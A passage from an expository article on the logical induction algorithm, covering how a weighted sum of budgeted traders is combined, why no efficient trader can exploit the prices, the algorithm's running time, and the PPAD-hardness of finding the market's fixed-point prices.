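| 8 | 0.813 | $6.27 | budgets from $6 up |
| 10 | 0.804 | $7.88 | budgets from $8 up |

On day 4, the copies of trader 1 have a total weight of 1/2, and the remaining copies of trader 2 have a total weight of 1/16. Together they order 0.5 × (0.8 − p) + 0.0625 shares, which is zero at a price of 0.925. On day 5, the copy of trader 2 with a budget of 3 dollars has 7.5 cents left, so it makes one last, reduced purchase.

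Every dollar that trader 2 risks removes another of its copies and halves their combined weight. Its influence on the price soon fades, and the price returns to 0.80. Trader 1 still profits from the days when the price was too high, but if the sentence is false, its gains level off at about 65 cents. In the plain sum, it gained 20 cents every day.

### Why the combined trader wins if any member does

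Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if any efficient trader exploits the prices, TradingFirm exploits them too. Suppose trader k exploits the prices. It still exploits them if it makes no trades before day k, and by the third property of Budgeter, it also does so when limited to some budget b. The version of trader k with both restrictions has weight 2^-(k+b) in the sum.

All the other copies can reduce TradingFirm's total only by losing money, and a copy with budget b′ can lose at most b′ dollars. The most they can lose together, allowing for their weights, is therefore less than the sum of b′ × 2^-(k′+b′) over all traders k′ and budgets b′. This sum is the product of two simpler ones:

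(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 1 × 2 = 2

So in every plausible world on every day,

TradingFirm's total ≥ 2^-(k+b) × (the total of trader k with budget b) − 2

The exploiting copy's total has no upper limit. Its weight may be tiny, but it is positive and never changes, so the right-hand side has no upper limit either. The copy's losses are bounded, so TradingFirm's are too. TradingFirm therefore exploits the prices.

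The proof depends on weights that shrink much faster than the budgets grow. If the copy with budget b had a weight proportional to 1/(b(b + 1)), the weights would have a finite sum. But the total possible loss would be proportional to 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which is infinite, so the other copies' losses could cancel any gain.

### The algorithm and its proof

LIA now alternates between TradingFirm and MarketMaker. If P(n) stands for the prices on day n, the whole algorithm is

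P(n) = MarketMaker(TradingFirm(P(1), …, P(n−1)), P(1), …, P(n−1))

On day 1 there are no earlier prices, and TradingFirm contains only the first trader on the list. MarketMaker sets prices for the sentences this trader trades. On day 2, TradingFirm checks how much of its budget each copy of the first trader has left in each plausible world, adds the second trader and gives MarketMaker a new formula. On each later day it adds one more trader. TradingFirm writes its formula from past prices alone, and MarketMaker then chooses today's prices to suit that formula. Every step finishes in finite time, so the prices are computable.

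*LIA satisfies the logical induction criterion for every deductive process.* Suppose some efficient trader exploited LIA's prices. Then TradingFirm would exploit them too, so its possible gains would have no upper limit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gain below 1 dollar in every world, so no efficient trader can exploit the prices.

The proof works for any ordering of the list. Moving a trader from place 5 to place 5,000 shrinks its weight by a factor of 2^4995, but the weight stays above zero. Early prices, however, depend heavily on the order, because only the first ten traders take part on day 10, and they may be useless.

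Slower traders can still beat LIA. A trader with unlimited time can run LIA to compute the day's prices before placing its order. It can then bet on a sentence that is true exactly when that sentence's own price is below 0.50. Because it has already computed the price, it knows whether to buy or sell, and it gains at least 50 cents once the sentence is proved or disproved. If it waits for each bet to be settled before making the next, it never has more than a dollar at risk, so it exploits the prices. The same strategy beats any computable market of this kind if the trader runs that market's program instead. A logical inductor can therefore withstand all efficient traders but not all computable ones.

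### Earlier mixtures of bettors

The weighted sum is much older than logical induction. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009), a history of betting in the theory of randomness, traces it to the French mathematician Jean Ville in the 1930s. Ville was responding to Richard von Mises, who had defined a random sequence of coin tosses as one whose long-run frequencies do not change when tosses are selected by a rule. In betting terms, von Mises's player may skip any toss, always stakes the same amount and can go into unlimited debt. The player wins if the average gain per bet does not tend to zero.

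Ville found this definition too narrow. If a player's winnings grow slowly but without limit, and the player never goes into debt, something is surely wrong with the coin, even if the average gain per bet tends to zero. Ville's players start with a fixed sum, may stake any part of what they have, and can never go below zero. They win if their capital has no upper limit. Garrabrant and colleagues define exploitation in nearly the same way, but adapt the condition to bets that may stay open forever.

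Because no player's capital can be negative, a weighted sum of such players wins whenever one of them does. TradingFirm's proof is a version of this argument. If each copy starts with money equal to its budget, its capital can't fall below zero in any plausible world. The 2 dollars in the proof are the weighted total of this starting money.

Ville's followers also use a mixture to deal with facts that a player cannot know. Suppose that in some sequence of zeros and ones, the ones never outnumber the zeros. If the zeros' lead grows without limit, a player who always bets the same small amount on zero gets rich. Otherwise, there is some number d that the lead keeps returning to and, after some time T, never falls below. Whenever the lead equals d after time T, the next digit must be a zero, so a player who knows d and T can bet on it without risk. A player who doesn't know them can divide the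 money among infinitely many strategies, one for each pair of d and T. TradingFirm handles unknown budgets in the same way.

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff used a similar mixture for prediction. He combined the forecasts of all programs that fit the data so far, giving longer programs smaller weights. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as a Solomonoff-style approach to uncertainty about logic. A later section compares what the two methods guarantee.

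Mathematicians then asked whether one player could replace all the others, and the answer depends on what the players are allowed to compute. *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2020) describes how Claus-Peter Schnorr linked Ville's players to the leading definition of randomness, due to Per Martin-Löf. Schnorr's result concerns players whose capital a program can approximate from below, without indicating how close the approximation is. One of these players is universal, meaning that it wins on every sequence on which any of them wins. However, Schnorr objected to players of this kind and also studied ones with computable capital. Svozil points out that approximations to a player's wealth do not by themselves yield orders that a program can place. LIA could not use a player known only through such approximations, because MarketMaker needs exact formulas.

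No polynomial-time player is universal among polynomial-time players. Given any such player, a program can run it and choose each outcome in a sequence of tosses so that the player's capital never increases. Computing this sequence takes only polynomial time, so a second polynomial-time player can compute each outcome in advance, bet everything on it and double its money at every toss. The first player gains nothing on the same sequence, so it is not universal.

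A universal player needs somewhat more time than the players it combines. *Resource bounded Kučera-Gács Theorems* (2026) builds one for all players that take at most t(n) steps, and it runs in about t(n) × n × log n steps. If t grows slightly faster than every polynomial, as n^(log n) does, this player combines all polynomial-time players. Combining strategies thus takes fairly little extra time when the bets are on coin tosses, where every bet pays even money and the next toss settles it. Combining traders in TradingFirm is harder because it also requires tracking open bets across many plausible worlds.

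### Markets of Kelly bettors

The closest relative of LIA in machine learning is a model of prediction markets. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market in which each participant has a belief about an event and bets by the Kelly rule, staking the fraction of wealth that maximizes long-run growth. They prove that the price at which buyers and sellers balance is the average of the participants' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

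Suppose two bettors each own half the money, and one puts the probability of an event at 0.9 and the other at 0.5. The price is 0.7. The first bettor stakes two thirds of its wealth on the event, and the second stakes two sevenths of its wealth against it. If the event happens, the first bettor's share of the money rises to about 0.64 and the second's falls to about 0.36. If they keep the same beliefs, the next price is about 0.76.

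Bayes' theorem gives the same new shares if each bettor is treated as a hypothesis with a prior probability of one half. In a simulation with 100 bettors, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then wealth had concentrated among bettors who put its probability near two thirds. The bettors' beliefs stayed fixed, so the market learned only because money moved from worse forecasters to better ones.

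Beygelzimer and colleagues also bound the market's errors, measured as the sum of ln(1/p) over all rounds, where p is the probability the forecast gave to what actually happened. The market's total exceeds that of any bettor by at most ln(1/w), where w is that bettor's starting share of the money. With 100 equally rich bettors, this bound is about 4.6, however many rounds there are. The proof uses the fact that no bettor can own more than all the money in the market. TradingFirm's proof uses a similar fact, that no member's gains can greatly exceed those of the whole firm.

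Bettors in this model can also be "fractional" Kelly bettors, who stake only part of the recommended amount, say a fifth. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as full Kelly betting with a belief that is one fifth the bettor's own and four fifths the market price. A bettor with a fraction of zero accepts the market price, makes no bet and has no influence on the price. However, the market as a whole did worse in a simulation where every bettor used a fraction of one fifth. The price depended too much on recent events and kept fluctuating after the observed frequency had settled.

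### Traders that make no forecasts

Solomonoff's programs and Kelly bettors all supply probabilities, so the combined forecast is a weighted average. LIA has no probabilities to average because its traders supply orders that depend on the prices, so it has to search for a fixed point instead.

A trader can exploit a single fact without estimating anything else. For example, a trader can buy 1 − p − q shares each of A and "not A", where p and q are the market's probabilities for them. This strategy uses the fact that the two probabilities should add up to 1, and doesn't require an estimate of whether A is true. A forecaster would have to assign a probability to A, and would lose its weight in the mixture if that probability turned out badly.

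Traders also respond to today's prices, which already reflect all the other traders' orders. A trader that detects a small bias in the prices of some class of sentences can bet on that bias alone and stop when it disappears. A fractional Kelly bettor similarly mixes the market price with its own belief, but it still needs to have that belief.

A Kelly bettor that forecasts well gains wealth, and its influence on the price grows automatically. In TradingFirm, by contrast, the traders' weights never change. A trader's past gains let it risk more before it reaches its budget, but Budgeter never enlarges an order, so a trader bets more as it gets richer only if its own strategy places larger orders.

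Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as an extension of the Kelly market to events that include every sentence of a formal language. The Kelly market's bound on forecasting errors does not carry over to LIA, whose proof limits only how much traders can win. Events in the Kelly market settle at the end of each round, so the market's errors can be compared with each bettor's. LIA's traders make no forecasts to compare, and some of their bets never settle.

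## What one day's prices cost to compute

On day n, LIA runs n clocked programs, works out which worlds are still plausible, combines all the budgeted orders into one formula, and searches for prices at which those orders together gain almost nothing. Every step ends, but most take exponentially long. The running time depends mainly on m, the number of different sentences the traders have mentioned.

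### Running the traders

On day n, a clock stops trader k after f(k, n) steps, so running the first n traders takes at most f(1, n) + … + f(n, n) steps. Each trader's step limit is a polynomial in n, but the list contains polynomials of every degree, so no single polynomial bounds the sum on all days.

The clocks also limit m, because a program can't write more symbols than it has steps. If trader k has the clock n^k, the ten traders on day 10 can write a total of about 11 billion symbols. Suppose instead that the exponent goes up by one only when k doubles. Trader 1 then has the clock n, traders 2 and 3 have n², traders 4 to 7 have n³, and traders 8 to 15 have n⁴. The total for day 10 falls to 34,210 symbols, but the first trader with the clock n^10 joins on day 512 instead of day 10.

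A designer can slow the list down as much as they like, for example by inserting thousands of traders that never trade. LIA remains a logical inductor because every efficient trader still joins eventually. But m can't stay below any fixed polynomial forever, because for every exponent c, some efficient trader orders n^c different sentences on day n, in amounts so small that it never uses up its budget. Once that trader joins, m is at least n^c.

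*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses slow admission for a related kind of agent, where it removes almost all of the extra computation. The agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, then bids that reward in an auction, up to its wealth. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much lose wealth. If every hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent needs that many steps multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer wants.

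The auction takes little computation because the agent only has to find the largest number on a short list, and the reward settles each bet at once. LIA has to handle bets that stay open and orders that depend on today's prices. Slow admission makes these problems smaller on any given day, but they still grow exponentially with m.

### Checking worlds and writing the formula

Budgeter has to compute how much each trader could lose in every plausible world. If a trader has traded m sentences over all days so far, there are 2^m combinations of truth values to consider. A trader that has bought ten new sentences a day since day 1 has traded 100 by day 10, which gives 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, combinations.

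Budgeter must check whether each combination is compatible with the day's list of proved sentences. Suppose a trader has bought A and B, and the list contains "if A then C" and "if B then not C". A and B can't both be true, but Budgeter can detect this only by considering C, which doesn't appear in the trader's trades. This is a satisfiability problem, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false makes all of the given formulas true. Garrabrant and colleagues try every assignment to the basic sentences that occur on the list. Satisfiability is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

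Producing the list can also take a lot of computation. Suppose the list for day n contains every theorem with a proof of at most n characters, in an alphabet of 50 symbols. A program that tries all strings has about 10^17 to check on day 10. A deductive process that adds theorems more slowly avoids this search, and LIA accepts any computable deductive process.

Budgeter then writes its scaling factor into the trader's formula. The factor is a minimum over all plausible worlds, and today's prices haven't been computed yet, so the formula must include a term for every plausible world, of which there can be 2^m. TradingFirm combines these formulas for each of the n traders and each budget from 1 dollar up to C, the limit beyond which larger budgets make no difference. The combined formula therefore has up to n × C × 2^m scaled terms. With 10 traders, 10 sentences and a C of 20, it has up to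 204,800.

C can be far larger than 20, because traders can name intermediate results and reuse them. For example, a trader can define v1 as 2, v2 as v1 × v1, v3 as v2 × v2, and so on. v10 is then 2^512, which is more than 10^154. A trader can write an order for this many shares in almost no time, but TradingFirm must then include a copy of it for every whole-dollar budget up to more than 10^154.

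### A bound on the price search

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that MarketMaker's search will end, but not how soon. A grid of evenly spaced prices gives a limit on how long it can take. If changing each price by at most d changes the most the combined trader can gain in any world by at most L × d, then L measures how sharply that gain responds to prices.

A program can calculate a suitable L from the trader's formula. For a sum, it adds the L values of the two parts. For a maximum, it takes the larger of the two. For a product, it multiplies each factor's L by the largest possible size of the other factor and adds the results. The safe reciprocal 1/max(1, x) never increases L.

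Now place L × 2^n evenly spaced prices between 0 and 1 for each sentence, rounding up if necessary. Every price is then within 2^-n/L of a grid price, so some point on the grid is at most that far from the fixed point in every sentence. The trader can't gain anything at the fixed point, so at the grid point it gains at most

L × 2^-n/L = 2^-n

This is exactly the tolerance for day n. MarketMaker therefore never has to try more than

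(L × 2^n)^m

candidates. With L = 10, n = 10 and m = 10, there are 10,240 prices for each sentence and about 1.3 × 10^40 candidates. Checking each of them in 1,024 worlds takes about 1.3 × 10^43 tests. At a billion billion tests a second, this would take about 4 × 10^17 years, or 30 million times the age of the universe.

MarketMaker can avoid the factor of 1,024. It must account for every combination of truth values, even contradictory ones, so it can find the trader's best case one sentence at a time, counting each sentence the trader buys as true and each one it sells as false. This takes ten steps instead of 1,024. Budgeter can't use this shortcut because it considers only plausible worlds, where the truth value of one sentence may depend on that of another.

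The search can also end much earlier than the bound suggests. For the trader that buys 0.8 − p shares, L is 1.8, so the grid for day 10 has 1,844 prices, but the search through fractions with increasing denominators found 4/5 on its eleventh try. The next section covers whether a smarter method can always avoid searching the grid.

Budgets can make L larger. Suppose a trader wants one share but has only 0.001 dollars left to lose under its budget. Budgeter lets it buy the whole share at a price of 0.001 dollars, but only half a share at 0.002. A price change of 0.001 dollars thus halves the order, and the grid has to be fine enough to handle such sharp changes.

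### Do the exponentials multiply or stack?

Three things grow exponentially here: the number of candidate price lists, the number of worlds and the size of the budgeted formula. It is tempting to call LIA "triply exponential" for this reason, but that term normally refers to a tower of exponents such as 2^(2^(2^n)). The three factors multiply instead. Even without the shortcut for checking worlds, their product is

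(L × 2^n)^m × 2^m × (n × C × 2^m) = n × C × (L × 2^(n+2))^m

If L and C stay fixed, this is a single exponential with an exponent of roughly m × n. For n = 5, the product 2^n × 2^n × 2^n is 32,768, while the tower 2^(2^(2^n)) has more than a billion digits.

However, L and C can change from day to day, and they can produce a double exponential. Suppose a trader writes n lines of repeated squaring on day n, ending with the number v = 2^(2^(n−1)). It then orders v × (0.5 − p²) shares of a sentence that nobody else trades, where p is the sentence's price. The order is zero only when p is the square root of one half, and v is so large that even a tiny error in p produces a large order. MarketMaker therefore has to match this square root to about 150 decimal places on day 10 and about 160 million on day 30.

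In this example, L is at least as large as v, so the grid has more than 2^(2^(n−1)) points even though there is only one sentence. Repeated halving would find the price much faster, but writing down the answer would still take exponential time. The search time doesn't become triply exponential, because no combination of the permitted operations grows faster than repeated squaring.

The grid also lets us compute a limit for each search before it starts. If the searches in the deductive process and the list of traders can be limited in the same way, LIA is primitive recursive, meaning that it needs only loops whose length is fixed before they start. Its running time is huge but, like that of every primitive recursive program, grows more slowly than some computable functions.

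### Why LIA has no definite running time

Garrabrant and colleagues don't state a running time for LIA. They call it "underspecified" because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational numbers. A bad order can make LIA arbitrarily slow; MarketMaker might, for example, try a trillion unsuitable price lists before it reaches a suitable one. Searching the grid removes the dependence on the order of the rational numbers, but the order of the traders still affects m, L and C.

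*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which discusses logical inductors as a model of bounded reasoning, points out that the theory gives no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for various tasks. The grid bound doesn't provide them either, because it only limits the work for a single day, and someone who wants a sensible price for a particular conjecture also needs to know how many days to wait. Admitting traders slowly reduces each day's computation but may increase the number of days needed. A later section examines this trade-off.

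### No logical inductor runs in polynomial time

A different algorithm might avoid much of the computation LIA does. But if a theory can describe computations, as Peano arithmetic can, no logical inductor over that theory can compute its prices in polynomial time, even though the traders run in polynomial time.

Suppose a market's program could compute each day's prices in polynomial time. The slow trader that beats LIA runs LIA's program each day and then bets on that day's sentence "my price today is below 0.5". The same trader would be efficient against this market, because the program it runs would take only polynomial time.

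The trader also satisfies the rule that formulas must be continuous, because its order for the day is the number 1 or −1, which doesn't vary with the price. The trader's program makes the abrupt choice between buying and selling before it outputs the formula. Traders normally can't do this because they don't have the day's prices when they write their formulas.

As before, the trader gains at least 50 cents on every settled bet, and it keeps its risk bounded by waiting until one bet is settled before it places the next. To find out whether a bet is settled, it has to check whether the list of proved sentences implies the sentence it bet on or that sentence's negation, which can take too long for an efficient trader. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a test called "maybe open", which they use in a proof about sentences whose truth values look random. On day n, the trader runs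 the check on the lists for days 1 to n, spending at most n steps on each. If any check finishes and shows that the sentence is settled, the trader can bet again. Otherwise, it treats the bet as open. The test takes on the order of n² steps.

This test can detect a settled bet late, but it never counts a bet as settled too early. If the proof appears on day 40 and checking that day's list takes 3,000 steps, the trader may not detect the proof until day 3,000, when it can first spend that many steps on the check. It eventually detects that this bet and every later one are settled, because the theory can prove what the market's program outputs and so settle each sentence.

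The trader therefore places infinitely many bets. After k of them are settled, it is at least k/2 dollars ahead, minus at most 50 cents for the bet still open. Even if it can bet only on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, its gains have no upper limit and its risk is bounded. It therefore exploits the market, so the market is not a logical inductor.

The same argument shows that, for every polynomial, a logical inductor must take longer than that polynomial to price the day's sentence on all but finitely many days. Suppose instead that, for some fixed c, a market's program finds this price within n^c steps on infinitely many days n. A trader can run the program for n^c steps on each day n and bet only when it finishes in time and no earlier bet is open. This trader also places infinitely many bets, so the argument still applies.

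Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar limit for their agents. To meet their standard, an agent must keep testing any hypothesis that continues to promise more reward than the agent expects, and it tests a hypothesis by following its recommendation. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could run the agent's program, recommend an option the agent is not about to choose, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis as the standard requires.

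For those agents, the limit nearly matches the auction's running time, which exceeds that of a single hypothesis only by a slowly growing factor. For logical inductors, the gap is wide. The self-referential bets show only that the running time must exceed every polynomial, while LIA's grid search can take doubly exponential time.

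## Why fixed points are hard to find

MarketMaker's brute-force search may need up to (L × 2^n)^m tries because it doesn't use the price lists it rejects. The trader's orders at each rejected list show which prices are too low and which are too high, and a better search could use this information. It leads quickly to a suitable price when there is only one sentence. But a search that was always fast for many sentences would also quickly solve a large family of problems with no known fast algorithm, including computing equilibria in games.

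### Two meanings of "close"

A list of prices V is an *approximate fixed point* of a map F at accuracy ε if F changes no price in V by more than ε. Such a point can be far from any true fixed point. Suppose a trader buys 0.001 × (0.8 − p) shares at price p. The only fixed point of the price-adjustment rule is then 0.8. But at a price of 0 the trader buys 0.0008 shares, so the rule moves the price by only 0.0008, and 0 is an approximate fixed point at accuracy 0.001.

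MarketMaker can accept this price on day 10, because the trader could gain at most 0.0008 dollars and the tolerance is 1/1024. An accurate enough approximate fixed point also works for any other trader. Suppose the rule moves no price by more than ε, and the trader never orders more than T shares of a sentence, where T is at least 1. If the rule adds the whole order to the price, the order is for at most ε shares and can't gain more than ε dollars. If the rule cuts the price off at 0 or 1, the price was already within ε of that end, so the trader gains at most ε dollars per share, or T × ε on that sentence. With m sentences, the total gain is at most m × T × ε.

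An accuracy of 2^-n/(m × T) therefore meets the tolerance for day n. With ten sentences and orders of up to ten shares, this is about one part in 100,000 on day 10.

### Following a path to a fixed point

Brouwer's theorem has a proof that doubles as a search method. Take two sentences, A and B, and divide the square of possible price pairs into a fine grid of small triangles. Then colour each corner of each triangle according to what the adjustment rule does there:

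- red if A's price is above 0 and the rule does not raise it
- blue if the corner is not red, B's price is above 0 and the rule does not raise it
- white in all other cases

A triangle with one corner of each colour has a white corner, where the rule lowers neither price, a corner where it does not raise A's price, and a corner where it does not raise B's price. Because the corners are close together and the rule is continuous, it can barely move either price at any of them, so each corner is an approximate fixed point.

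We can find such a triangle by walking through doors, where a door is a side with one white end and one red end. If a triangle has a door, either its third corner is blue or it has exactly one other door. A walk that enters a triangle through a door can therefore leave through another one, unless the triangle has all three colours. The walk never visits a triangle twice, because no triangle has more than two doors.

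The walk also needs a place to start. The square's only outside doors are on the edge where B's price is 0. That edge starts with a white corner, ends with a red one and has no blue corners. If we add a row of corners just outside this edge, the first one white and the rest red, the enlarged square has exactly one outside door. A walk that enters there can't get out again, so it must end at a triangle with three colours.

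The walk may be very long. With 10,240 steps for each price, the square contains about 210 million triangles, and the path can pass through a large fraction of them.

### PPAD

Christos Papadimitriou introduced the class PPAD in 1991 to capture problems of this kind. In one such problem, each point of a graph is named by a string of 100 zeros and ones. One short program computes the next point from a point's name, and another computes the previous one. The graph therefore consists of separate lines and loops. The point 000…0 starts a line, which must end somewhere because the graph is finite. The task is to find any point other than 000…0 where a line starts or ends.

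Anyone can check a proposed answer by running the two programs. But the line may have about 10^30 points, far too many to follow one by one. A fast method would have to use the programs' code to skip ahead.

PPAD contains every search problem that a fast program can translate into this one. In the walk through the square, the triangles are the points and the doors connect them. The white end of every door is on the same side of the walker, which gives the path a direction. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, calls the hardest problems in PPAD complete. A fast algorithm for one complete problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

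Papadimitriou showed that the search for a three-coloured triangle belongs to PPAD, and Chen and Deng proved in 2009 that it is PPAD-complete (see *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, 2026). Their result holds even in two dimensions, but it requires a grid with exponentially many points and a program that computes each point's colour.

The best-known PPAD-complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Nash used a Brouwer map to prove that equilibria exist. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou later showed that computing equilibria is as hard as computing approximate Brouwer fixed points. In *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved this even for two players. They also showed that no algorithm can approximate such equilibria in time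 polynomial in both the size of the game and 1/ε, unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time.

### Hardness at low accuracy

Fixed points can be hard to find even when only low accuracy is required. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis proved in 1989 that methods which can only evaluate the map at chosen points may need exponentially many evaluations. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and a later one by Aviad Rubinstein. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, even for randomized methods and even if the map's steepness and the required accuracy stay fixed.

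This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it doesn't rule out a faster method for MarketMaker, which has the trader's complete formula and could exploit its structure. Rubinstein's *Computational Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium in Large Games* (2014) shows that finding an approximate fixed point is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, even for algorithms that can read the program for the map. This holds for some constant accuracy and some constant limit on steepness.

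How large that constant can be depends on the form of the problem. A *generalized circuit* is a set of variables between 0 and 1, each of which has to match the output of a simple gate. Gates can add, subtract, compare or apply logical operations such as "not" and "or". Because the gates may form loops, calculating the variables in order may not work. For example, if x must equal 1 − y and y must equal x, the only solution is x = y = 1/2.

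If each gate may be wrong by 1/2, setting every variable to 1/2 always works. Deligkas, Fearnley, Hollender and Melissourgos proved that the problem is PPAD-hard for every constant error below 1/10. They used a puzzle called Pure-Circuit, in which each variable is 0, 1 or undetermined. Its most important gate, PURIFY, copies an input of 0 or 1 to both of its outputs. If the input is undetermined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* that the exact threshold for generalized circuits is 1/6. The problem is PPAD-complete for every constant error below that and solvable in polynomial time for every constant error at or above it.

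Finding exact fixed points belongs to another class, FIXP, which Etessami and Yannakakis defined for maps built from arithmetic operations, maxima and minima. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) reports that they proved finding an exact equilibrium of a three-player game is complete for FIXP. They also showed that FIXP shrinks to PPAD if the maps are piecewise linear, which rules out multiplying two variables. Trading strategies use the operations of FIXP, so finding the exact prices in the Fixed Point Lemma is a FIXP problem, but MarketMaker needs only approximate prices.

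### Turning a fixed-point problem into a pricing problem

These difficulties matter because traders can produce hard maps as well as easy ones. A trader can turn any map F from price lists to price lists into orders, as long as a trading strategy can express F. It picks one unrelated sentence for each coordinate and buys F_i(V) − V_i shares of sentence i, where V_i is the sentence's price and F_i(V) is the price that F assigns to it.

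If F_i(V) is above V_i, the trader buys. Its gain if the sentence is true is

(F_i(V) − V_i) × (1 − V_i) ≥ (F_i(V) − V_i)²

because F_i(V) is at most 1. If F_i(V) is below V_i, the trader sells. Its gain if the sentence is false is

(V_i − F_i(V)) × V_i ≥ (F_i(V) − V_i)²

because F_i(V) is at least 0. MarketMaker guards against every combination of truth values, including the one that favours the trader on every sentence. In that world the total gain is at least the sum of all the squared errors, so it is at least the square of each single error. If MarketMaker finds prices at which the trader can gain at most e dollars, every coordinate of F(V) is therefore within √e of V.

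The loop of two gates is a small example. Let p be the price of A and q the price of B. The map sends (p, q) to (1 − q, p), so the trader buys 1 − q − p shares of A and p − q shares of B. At prices of 0.6 and 0.5, it sells 0.1 shares of A and buys 0.1 shares of B. If A is false and B is true, it gains 6 cents on A and 5 cents on B. The total gain of 11 cents, or 0.11 dollars, is well above the sum of the squared errors, which is 0.02. The trader stops trading only when both prices are 0.5.

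Applying this map repeatedly does not find the solution. Starting from (0.6, 0.5), it produces (0.5, 0.6), (0.4, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4) and then (0.6, 0.5) again.

Larger circuits work the same way, with one sentence for each variable. A trader's formula can't contain the sudden jumps of a logical gate, but ramps can replace them. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) uses the ramp (x − τ)/(1 − 2τ), cut off at 0 and 1. With τ = 1/8, the output is 0 for inputs up to 1/8 and 1 for inputs from 7/8, rising linearly in between. One minus this ramp behaves like "not", and the ramp of max(x, y) behaves like "or". A similar ramp in y − x replaces the comparison gate. Trading strategies can express all of these, and none of the ramps has a slope above 4, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the extreme steepness that repeated squaring can produce.

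The tolerance is 1/64 on day 6 and smaller on later days. At 1/64, each gate is wrong by at most 1/8, which is below the threshold of 1/6. A method that could always find prices at this tolerance in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time algorithm for a PPAD-complete problem, and so for every problem in PPAD.

The task is also no harder than PPAD if the trader's formula is quick to evaluate and its steepness is at most exponential. Etessami and Yannakakis proved that finding approximate fixed points of maps with these properties is in PPAD, a result that *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026) applies to bidding. As shown above, a sufficiently accurate fixed point of the adjustment rule meets MarketMaker's tolerance. MarketMaker's task is therefore PPAD-complete for these formulas.

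### What the reduction leaves open

The reduction allows any trader, but LIA always gives MarketMaker the same kind of trader, TradingFirm's weighted sum. A trader that encodes hard circuits is on TradingFirm's list, since it can write its formula in polynomial time. Its small weight in that sum only delays the problem. Suppose all copies of this trader together have a weight of 2^-20, none of them has run out of budget, and no other trader trades its sentences. MarketMaker then keeps each squared error below 2^20 × 2^-n. From day 26 on, this bound is at most 1/64, so the prices again solve the circuit to within 1/8.

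However, other traders on the list do trade the same sentences, and some buy everything. Their orders shift the fixed point away from the circuit's solution. The reduction doesn't show that anyone could still recover the solution from LIA's prices, or that the combined formula is hard on typical days. It does show that a fast replacement for MarketMaker would have to exploit some special feature of TradingFirm's formula.

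The logical induction criterion also requires less than MarketMaker guarantees. Suppose the circuit trader bets every day on fresh, unrelated sentences that arithmetic never settles, and the market prices them all at 0.5. The trader's possible gains may grow without limit, but so do its possible losses, because every combination of truth values stays plausible. The trader therefore doesn't exploit the market, even though the prices solve none of its circuits. MarketMaker rules out almost all gains every day, which a different kind of logical inductor might not need to do. Such an inductor would still need more than polynomial time because of the bets on its own prices.

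### Random prices and calibrated forecasts

The problem becomes much easier if the market may choose its prices at random. The market starts from any list of prices and repeatedly moves each price by a small multiple of the trader's order, keeping it between 0 and 1. After K steps, it picks one of the K lists at random. By a standard argument about learning from feedback, a suitable step size limits the trader's average gain in every world to m × G/√K, where m is the number of sentences and G is the largest order for any sentence. With ten sentences and orders of at most one share, 6,400 steps limit the average gain to 1/8 of a dollar. The number of steps needed grows with the square of m rather than exponentially.

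Anagnostides and colleagues find a sharp boundary between easy and hard relaxations of this kind. An *expected fixed point* is a random point V whose average is the same before and after the map is applied, and efficient algorithms exist for finding one. In a *fixed set*, each point is an average of the images of points in the set. The four price pairs in the cycle above form a fixed set. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a fixed set of polynomial size is PPAD-hard when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the number of dimensions.

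Their argument is easiest to see for a cycle. They replace F with a map that moves each point V only a tiny fraction of the way towards F(V). Because each move is small, the points on a short cycle of this map are close together. The moves around a cycle add up to zero, and moves from nearby points are nearly equal, so each move must be close to zero. Any point on the cycle is then an approximate fixed point of F.

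Random prices can't replace MarketMaker, because a sentence about the market's own price can depend on the random choice. Forecasters that don't use randomness face a similar obstacle. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a forecast near 70 percent. Weak calibration smooths this test so that tiny changes in a forecast have little effect on the result, and forecasters can pass the smoothed test without randomness.

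In *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (2012), Hazan and Kakade proved that weak calibration is hard when each forecast covers many possible outcomes. If an algorithm's calibration error fell as a fixed power of ε and its running time was polynomial in both 1/ε and the dimension of the forecasts, randomized programs could solve every problem in PPAD in polynomial time.

A simulated game connects calibrated forecasting to finding equilibria. In each round, the forecaster predicts how all the players will act, and the players respond to that prediction. Over many rounds, calibration makes the predictions agree with the responses. A prediction that is nearly a best reply to itself is an approximate equilibrium.

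In 2025, Peng and, separately, Fishelson and colleagues published efficient algorithms for calibration in many dimensions. These algorithms are consistent with Hazan and Kakade's result, which rules out only methods that remain efficient as the required error shrinks.

### Easier cases

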